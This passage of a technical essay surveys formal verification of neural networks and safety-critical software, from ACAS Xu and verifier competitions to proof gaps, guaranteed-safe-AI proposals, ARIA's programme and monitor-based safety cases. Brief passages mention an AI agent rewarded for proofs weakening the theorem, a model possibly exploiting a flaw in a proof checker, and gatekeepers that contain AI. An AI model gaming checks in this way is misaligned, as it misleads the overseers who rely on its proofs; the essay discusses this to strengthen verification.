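| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
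| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Out of time on the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

For the last property, Reluplex took about 11 hours to find an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so in this case the formal check did not find a fault that trials had missed. The proofs for the other properties go beyond the simulations because they cover every input in their regions.

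The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the engineers had specified a requirement they did not need. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. These include the five on which Reluplex ran out of time.

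### From one answer to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single answer. In flight, the system gives advice repeatedly, and the aircraft's response changes the input to the next decision. If the advice alternated between left and right, every answer might satisfy its property while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead. Katz and colleagues did not determine whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions, but they suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion.

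That analysis treats the encounter as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous movement with separate decisions. Suppose an intruder at the same height approaches at 200 metres per second, and the system tells the pilot to climb. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and then climbs at 7.5 metres per second. Suppose also that a collision requires the aircraft to be within 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. The pilot must then climb for 4 seconds to get clear, which is 9 seconds after the advice. The intruder covers 1,800 metres in that time, so with the 150-metre margin, the advice is safe whenever the intruder is at least 1,950 metres away when it is given. One calculation covers all those distances, provided the pilot and the intruder behave as assumed.

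In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues identified the positions and speeds from which the advice of ACAS X, the related system for large aircraft, is safe under a precise set of assumptions, and proved the result formally. In an earlier paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), they compared their safety theorem with the advice of the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted.

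Other engineers were testing ACAS X prototypes in simulation, including by adaptive stress testing. An engineer who has a formula for safe advice can check an entry in the system's table without simulating an encounter. If the entry conflicts with the formula, the theorem does not support the advice, but whether the aircraft would collide also depends on how the intruder moves. Comparing the table with the formula does not show that simulation would have missed these conflicts.

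Later work relaxed the assumptions about the intruder. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a page on verified flight manoeuvres, lists a 2023 paper in which Cleveland, Mitsch and Platzer model an ACAS X encounter as a game. In such a model, the proof must account for the intruder's choices.

Verifiers can now also check some complete control loops containing networks. In one set of competition tasks, engineers combined a controller, a model of its physical surroundings and a proposed set of safe states into one network. The verifier had to prove that no state in the set breaks the safety rule and no step leads out of the set. The same kind of induction works for DynamoDB's address plans. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These systems are small, with states described by two to six numbers, and the results depend on the model of the physics.

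### What verifiers can do now

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines branch and bound with linear relaxation on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines to tighten the bounds. Almost a third of the tasks concerned very small networks that classify sentences, and the tool settled all of these and 91 per cent of the rest.

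| Task | Parameters in the network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu rules | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentences keep their label when reworded | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Predictions for a power grid respect physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers keep an image's label | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign networks keep an image's label | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
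| An image network with 200 classes keeps the label | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image network, keeps the label | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Some of the VGGNet-16 tasks changed only one pixel, which leaves most units on or off as before. The much smaller transformers multiply together values that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds fit those products less closely. All 36 answers for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of those networks robust.

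Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. A false proof would be hard to expose, because the people who set these tasks had removed images for which a quick search found a counterexample. On other tasks, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers, and eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one. This doesn't show that ACT's transformer proofs are wrong, but they need independent checking.

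The competition also included a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, then uses linear relaxation without splitting to attempt proofs. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many. An ordinary search was therefore enough to find most faults in these networks, and the stronger verifier helped mainly by proving that regions contained no faults.

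The exception was a set of 60 tasks in which designers had hidden counterexamples so that slope-following searches would miss them. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this test, but vibecheck, the second-placed tool, found 39. Two researchers built vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

The 94 per cent applies to the competition's tasks and is not an estimate for networks in general. Participants vote on which tasks count towards the main result, and the people who set the tasks often remove the easiest ones. The selection also changes from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 sets of tasks in the main part, compared with 24 in 2026.

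A better measure for image networks is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that small changes cannot alter the label. Ladner and colleagues report this measure for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66 per cent for changes of up to two brightness levels. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6 per cent. A network trained to withstand changes of eight levels labelled 57.2 per cent of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

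These proofs cover the neighbourhoods of the test images. A new photograph from the car's camera will almost always lie outside them, so high certified accuracy is only statistical evidence about new images. The engineers also have to repeat the proofs after retraining because the weights have changed.

### What would count as a pedestrian

A proof that a detector's label stays the same across similar images does not show that the label is right. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a photograph, a verifier may prove that it also misses them in every similar image. To prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian, the verifier would need a mathematical description of the images that contain one.

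Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give an exact formula for a network's true error rate in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. The rate is the total probability, in real use, of all inputs on which the network disagrees with the correct answer. Engineers can't calculate it because nobody has a function that gives the correct answer for every image. They have only a finite set of examples labelled by people, who sometimes disagree about whether a dark shape is a pedestrian or a post.

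A second network can partly substitute for the missing description. In one set of competition tasks, a generator draws a small image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. A detector then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 tasks, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, but only ones that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws a vehicle in fog.

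"Never gives harmful advice" is harder still to define, because the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on who reads them. Advice to take a dose of medicine that is right for an adult may poison a child. An engineer could use a second model to judge whether answers are harmful, then try to prove that it never labels the first model's answers harmful, but any mistakes in the second model's judgments would carry over to the proof. Dolcetti and colleagues note more generally that properties are difficult to formalise for models that generate text or images, because there is no single correct label to compare with the output.

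### Language models

Even with a usable definition of harm, the number of possible prompts would be a serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only prompt a model must, in the worst case, try every prompt. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid this search, but only if the prompts in question have a compact description, such as a shared pattern.

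Current verifiers are also far from being able to handle networks the size of large language models. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of 200 tasks on transformers. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a million times as many as those transformers.

Researchers can prove narrower statements about parts of small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others, and the bounds hold for all small changes to the internal representation of a given text. The main tests covered the model's first two layers and used five text samples. Such a result can support an explanation of how part of the model works, but it does not restrict what the model writes.

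Another approach is to verify a small network that screens messages for a larger model. The sentence tasks in the competition use networks that recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks the smallest box containing all the rewordings the researchers generated for that sentence. It proved the networks correct on 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may match no real sentence, and a proof may not cover rewordings that nobody generated, because they can lie outside the box.

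### Certificates based on sampling

For larger networks, engineers can settle for a guarantee with a known chance of being wrong. *Randomized smoothing* only requires them to run the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and use the label it gives most often.

Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "pedestrian". If someone then changes the original image by a distance *d* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the distribution of noisy copies shifts by *d*/σ standard deviations. For any network, the share labelled "pedestrian" is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. The share stays above one half, so the label stays the same, as long as *d* is less than σ ×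 Φ⁻¹(*p*).

For example, let σ be 0.5 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". By the rule of three, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, so the label is safe for any change smaller than 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. With 10,000 copies the limit rises only to about 1.72. In an image with 150,528 colour values, a distance of 1.37 is enough to take one value from darkest to brightest, or to change all the values equally by less than one brightness level out of 255.

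The method scales well because it does not depend on the number of units. However, the guarantee applies to the majority label, not to the network's answer on the original image, so the system must run the network many times for each decision. Heavy noise also makes the images harder to recognise.

Two of the competition's tools offer another probabilistic method, *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, an engineer runs the network on 999 random inputs from a region and records the largest error. The chance that the next random input gives a larger error is at most one in 1,000. Because this kind of certificate limits only how often a random input fails, it would be correct for the network with the narrow spike, even though the 999 inputs would almost certainly miss the spike.

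### Proofs about the surrounding software

Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system as well as its learned component, and using statistical guarantees where formal verification is not feasible. Ordinary proofs can still cover part of the system. In the car, engineers could prove that the braking code stops it in time whenever the network overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by no more than 3 metres. The code would start braking 3 metres early, so at 25 metres per second it would brake at a reported distance of 42 metres instead of 39.

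This proof replaces a vague requirement for the network with a measurable one, so testers can estimate how often the network's error exceeds 3 metres. The proof of the braking code remains valid if engineers replace the network, but it guarantees nothing when the network fails to report the pedestrian. Engineers can also verify a separate monitor that overrides the network if the monitor detects danger.

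## What a proof leaves out

The proof that the braking code tolerates a 3-metre error is about a mathematical description of that code. The car runs machine instructions on a chip, and it relies on a compiler and other software that the proof assumes to be correct. Engineers call these parts the *trusted computing base*. A fault in them, or a mistake in the proved statement, can make the car fail even though the theorem is true.

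### A buffer overflow beneath verified code

Ten AI agents used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to write and verify lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent test it with fuzzers and sanitizers. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two faults outside it.

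The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, supporting software written in C++ that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, with the extra 24 bytes for its own records. The sum is 64-bit, so it wraps round to zero at 2^64, much as the braking controller's squared speed did at 65,536. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore reserves only 23. The runtime then copies data into that space as if it had reserved the full amount. An attacker can trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file that lists the size of its compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month.

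The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. The code tries to reserve as much memory as the size listed in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes crashes the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's archive reader.

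Neither fault contradicts the theorem about compressing and decompressing. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce. It also treats the program as a mathematical function, which cannot run out of memory.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging and fits earlier evidence. The author cites a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, and found faults in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

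In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 faults, none of them in the verified protocols themselves. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The faults came from false assumptions, mostly about how verified code interacts with unverified code, such as the routines that send messages or save data to disk. The researchers then built a tool to test those interactions, which could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

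Engineers can reduce what a proof takes on trust by proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did. The proof then no longer depends on the compiler being correct, but it still relies on descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should state which properties they proved and what they trusted, instead of calling software "formally verified". For lean-zip, such a statement would have listed the runtime as trusted and left the archive reader out of the proved parts.

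### Arithmetic that rounds

Many verifiers for neural networks assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, although the result would be 1 if the computer subtracted before adding 1. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders, depending on the software and on how many inputs they process together. Suppose a car brakes when such a sum in its neural network is above one half. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the car brakes, but the car might not brake if its processor adds the 1 first.

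Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can also hide a fault. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks with some enormous weights. Rounding hid the part of the network that misbehaved, and the verifier reported the network as safe. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard produced images whose labels changed under small alterations, even though a verifier had certified that this could not happen. They looked for images that the verifier could only just certify, where a tiny rounding error could change the result.

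A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding errors only make its results more conservative. It can also write out its proof for a separate program to check with exact fractions. Zombori and colleagues found that very small random changes to a network's weights exposed the behaviour they had hidden in it.

Even if the verifier's arithmetic is accurate, the car's computer still rounds, so the proof also needs a safety margin. If a network adds 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic and their absolute values total 100, the result can be wrong by at most about 0.006, regardless of the order of addition. A proof that "pedestrian" beats every other label by 0.001 therefore doesn't guarantee that the real network will choose "pedestrian". A lead of 0.1 is more than enough for that layer, though the engineer must also allow for errors carried over from earlier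 layers.

A conclusion about real numbers still holds for a network that uses rounded ones if its margin is larger than the worst rounding error, but somebody has to calculate that error for the hardware in use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used property-based testing tool Hypothesis, goes too far in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by calling such conclusions "completely irrelevant" to these networks.

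### Testing a checker for missed faults

A checker is also a program and can have faults. In the 2026 competition for network verifiers, some answers were wrong or unsupported. False alarms are fairly easy to find, because people investigate each alarm and discover that nothing is wrong. When a checker misses a fault, its result looks the same as it would for a correct program, so testers need cases that they know are faulty.

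*Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (Regehr and Livinskii, 2024) describes two ways to produce such cases for Alive2, a tool that compares a piece of code before and after a compiler has optimised it and tries to prove that the change was correct. Compiler developers rely on Alive2, and more than 600 reports about the LLVM compiler link to it. The cases have to be produced deliberately because real compiler errors are too rare to test the tool thoroughly.

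One way to test Alive2 is to generate random functions, make a small change to each, and run the original and altered versions. If their outputs differ, the two cannot be equivalent, and Alive2 must raise an alarm. If the outputs match, the testers discard the pair. Both versions must avoid operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, because compilers may treat those differently without being wrong.

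The other method came about by accident. The tool Minotaur searches for more efficient ways to compute each step of a program. It generates huge numbers of candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and uses Alive2 to reject the wrong ones. If Alive2 failed to reject one, Minotaur would put wrong code into the program. The developers routinely apply Minotaur to large open-source programs and then run those programs' own tests, which should catch many such mistakes.

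These searches found very little, which is good evidence for the features they tested. Regehr and Livinskii suspect that any remaining missed alarms involve features that neither method tests well, such as the attributes programmers attach to functions. The same idea works for network verifiers. Competition tasks with hidden counterexamples gave them networks that the task designers knew to be faulty.

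Proof assistants reduce this problem by leaving the final check to a small program, but that program can also have faults. Keles notes that when a new Lean proof appears, people now ask whether a language model might have exploited a flaw in the checker. Lean users increasingly run a separate tool to validate such proofs.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The braking controller's specification required the brakes to be on whenever the *true* stopping distance is at least the gap. Suppose an engineer writes "computed" in place of "true". The faulty controller now meets its specification. At 25.6 metres per second it computes a stopping distance of zero, which is less than any gap to an obstacle ahead, so the rule never requires it to brake at that speed. A correctly working proof assistant would accept a proof that the controller follows this rule.

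A statement can also be true because its conditions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example from Cornish and colleagues, who tested AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. They gave the systems a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3^*x* = 5 then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. One system translated the claim but required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could prove the false claim. A reviewer can catch this mistake by asking for one value of *x* that meets the assumption.

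Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe expert help is still necessary, but the figures they cite come from other researchers and support the argument. In one study, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 per cent of the translations meant the same as the originals. In another, AI models wrote TLA+ descriptions of real systems. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46 per cent on matching the code.

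The errors can be hard to spot. When asked to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines using a method called Raft, Claude essentially reproduced the description of Raft from the original research paper. That description passed every check but described little of Etcd's code. For ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader, a model kept every vote that a server received, whereas the real code replaces an old vote with a newer one from the same sender. A proof about either description could be correct but not apply to the program that people run. The same is true of the translation of the AWS model that merged a worker's steps.

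By contrast, language models do fairly well when they are given the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British government research agency, cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Models wrote programs that provably met 82 per cent of the specifications written in Dafny, 44 per cent of those in Verus and 27 per cent of those in Lean. These results aren't directly comparable with the translation studies, because the tasks differ, but they support the claim that proof is no longer the only bottleneck.

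The person or program that writes the proof may also have a reason to choose an easier statement to prove. If developers reward an AI agent for completing proofs, it can earn the reward by weakening the theorem instead of finding the fault. Reviewers can test the specification on a program they know is wrong and check whether the specification rejects it. They can also run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend such comparisons as a low-effort way to catch some translation errors. They prefer a mechanical translator where one exists, because repairing a faulty rule in it corrects the translation of every program that uses the rule.

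### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing this with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The specification can be probabilistic. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of a limit on how likely harm is, compared with doing nothing.

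Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a broader case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in permitted places or for a limited time. They also want DNA synthesizers to come with a proof that the machines cannot produce certain dangerous viruses.

The difficulty of the last of these depends on what the proof has to show. If the machine must refuse any order that matches a sequence on a fixed list, the theorem is mostly about software, and engineers could plausibly prove it. If the machine must refuse every sequence that could harm people, someone must first predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds interprets the proposal in this second sense and says it would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

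More generally, he objects that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

A proof, like a scenario test, covers only the situations that its model describes correctly. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million per situation, but its model may be wrong in one situation in a thousand, the overall limit is about one in a thousand, and a better proof will not lower it. A written model still has an advantage, because people can test its assumptions one at a time.

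### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's answers

Andrew Dickson argues that nobody should expect strong guarantees of this kind against the main dangers of AI in the near future, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and we have no complete set of usable rules for the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

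Even with the right rules, a model needs accurate data about the system's initial state. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, using a model of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, they collected 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a new virus is harmless or that a chatbot's answer will not mislead its readers.

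Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models. Researchers have begun to write some of them in Lean. This answer works better for a lock than for a human body. Nobody can calculate what a virus will do to a patient from the laws that govern atoms, and engineers usually fit their models to experiments instead of deriving them from fundamental physics.

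His stronger answer is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, with simple parts and wide safety margins, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. The analysis of the climbing aircraft worked this way. It assumed a slow climb and a late response, which covered the better cases too, so it did not need to simulate every molecule of air. Dickson is right that the result depends on assumptions about the pilot and the intruder, but it is still useful if those assumptions hold.

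Omohundro accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they are difficult, but he expects AI to change this by making proofs easier to produce. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and people would need to trust only the small program that checks the proof. Claude's proofs about existing libraries follow this pattern, which supports his prediction for software.

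Dickson had already agreed that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with models, specifications and data before advanced AI became dangerous. AI-written descriptions matched real programs poorly, which suggests that his doubt was reasonable, although those tests used the AI systems of their time and scores may improve quickly. The tests also concerned software, which researchers can read in full, while data about a living body are much harder to obtain.

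People must also know which machine a proof describes. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA machine cannot easily tell whether the machine's circuits match the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Supporters of the approach also consider this unsolved. Ammann lists it among the questions that need further research and suggests adapting cryptographic methods.

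A proof about a program's own behaviour also does not show that the behaviour is harmless to others. Suppose a program is allowed to send ordinary requests to databases on the internet, and a certain sequence of those requests triggers an unknown fault in one old database. For a proof to rule this out, its specification would have to describe every database the program might reach, including faults that nobody has found.

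Critics asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, and he said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. The evidence from verified software better supports this narrower goal. The goal does not cover what an AI might do outside the protected systems, and Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding elsewhere could be a huge problem. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He points out that anyone can turn a tool that only gives advice into an agent by asking it for the next action, carrying that action out, and repeating.

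### What ARIA has changed

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its actions against a specification.

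In April 2025, nine British teams were preparing applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one planned to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where companies had not adopted a promising learning method because it lacked safety guarantees. Another planned to check AI systems that manage business processes.

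ARIA then changed the programme twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped the planned second round of physical applications and focused on cybersecurity instead, though it let the existing projects finish. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

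ARIA attributes its move away from power grids and supply chains mainly to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to Dickson's argument. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. ARIA still hopes to return to physical systems as the programme's tools improve. But the move postpones the most informative test of Dickson's argument, a guaranteed AI system working in a physical setting.

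By October 2026, the programme had funded eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page on ARIA's site, describes the projects' aims but reports no results from them. It does report that the team on an earlier drug supply chain project interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work. The theoretical side had 22 projects in August, seven of them closed. ARIA expects these projects to lead to one long definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs.

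The cybersecurity call funds one team to attack the verified systems, on the assumption that proofs will miss things. The specification may be incomplete, the designers may have overlooked a route of attack, or the trusted computing base may rest on false assumptions. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, and the attackers spend one week trying to break it. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

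Verified components should withstand attack better than ordinary ones. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, systems with verified parts, including a helicopter that carries people, held up against determined attackers. But the ARIA call excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with software before it reaches the user. It estimates that only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that verified code could prevent.

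## Combining trials, searches and proofs in one safety argument

Even when parts of a system have been verified, somebody has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Proofs support some of that decision, while trials, scenario searches and inspection support the rest. Engineers combine this evidence in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

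### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as a hierarchy of claims. In the top claim, engineers state which failure they are limiting, how often it may happen and in what conditions. For the car with the camera, the top claim might be that it fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most one in 1,000 encounters on dry city streets. Engineers then break that claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each.

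| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The braking code stops the car in time if the network overestimates the distance by at most 3 metres | Proof | The compiler or the specification may be wrong |
| The network makes a larger error, or misses the pedestrian, at most once in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 random encounters without such an error | Customers may drive on different streets |
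| The brakes slow the car by at least 8 metres per second squared | Track tests with light and heavy loads | Worn tyres, wet leaves |
| The network and the braking code measure distance from the same point | Inspection and a test drive | Other mismatches between the two |
| No other hazard matters | Hazard analysis, scenario searches | Hazards nobody thought of |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the top claim. If the other four are true, the car can fail only when the network does, so the car fails at most once in 1,000 encounters.

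The doubts about each claim add up. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5 per cent. With 50 such claims, it could reach 50 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide software checking into three tasks. Engineers show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code beyond what was required, such as the unused functions in a library, does no harm. Engineers can in principle do all this perfectly. They cannot be as sure that the requirements are right, because these depend on assumptions about the outside world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such assumptions among the most fault-prone parts of the process.

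### A learned controller with a verified monitor

The second claim in the table is the hardest to strengthen, because showing a lower failure rate takes far more trials and nobody can prove that rate from the learned component's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the learned component less and adding a simpler component to guard it.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much a simple backup system can help. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up, and either can shut the reactor down.

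In a car, the main controller could be a network that chooses the speed. The monitor could be a short program that compares the distance measured by radar with the stopping distance and brakes if necessary. A *demand* is an occasion on which the car must brake to avoid a collision. A perfect monitor never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let *p* be the probability that the controller fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

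The car crashes only if both the controller and the monitor fail, and the monitor can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does. The probability of a crash is then at most the probability that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor has a fault doesn't vary between demands, so for an assessor who knows *p*, the probability that the controller fails on a demand, learning that the monitor has a fault would not change that probability. The assessor can therefore multiply *p* by *q*, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, to get the bound *p* × *q*.

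If both factors are 10^-3, the bound is 10^-6. By the rule of three, about 3,000 failure-free trials support the first factor, while showing 10^-6 directly would take about 3 million.

Nobody can multiply the failure rates of two ordinary controllers in this way, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

The result is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about whether the monitor is perfect. With these numbers, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the monitor is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is imperfect, in which case the pair may fail 1,000 times in a million demands. Every car in a fleet has the same monitor, so the fleet's owner will probably see no crashes of this kind but could see many.

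### Where the second number comes from

Trials can measure *p*, but *q* is a judgment about a single design. To show by counting that fewer than one in 1,000 monitors is imperfect, an assessor would need about 3,000 monitors built in the same way, with no fault ever found in any of them, and nobody has such a record.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible for software that engineers have analysed thoroughly. They cite the good record of aircraft software built to the strictest standards, but admit that people have no experience of assessing this probability. A proof helps make *q* small, but *q* must also allow for a wrong specification, a faulty proof tool and faults in anything else the monitor depends on. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found faults in all of them where verified code met unverified code. Those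 systems were far more complicated than a good monitor should be, but their faults make 10^-2 easier to defend than 10^-3.

An assessor may also be unsure of both *p* and *q*. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo for this case, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent sure that *p* is below 10^-4 and 90 per cent sure that *q* is below 10^-4 can be at least 85 per cent sure that the pair's failure rate is below 10^-8.

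The calculation so far leaves out causes that make both parts fail at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding about what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for these, which makes the bound approximately *C* + *p* × *q*. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10^-5 for such causes and will not accept a lower claim. Littlewood and Rushby use the same figure, partly to cover any other connection between an assessor's beliefs about the two parts.

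| Controller fails (*p*) | Monitor imperfect (*q*) | Common causes (*C*) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-3 | left out | 10^-6 |
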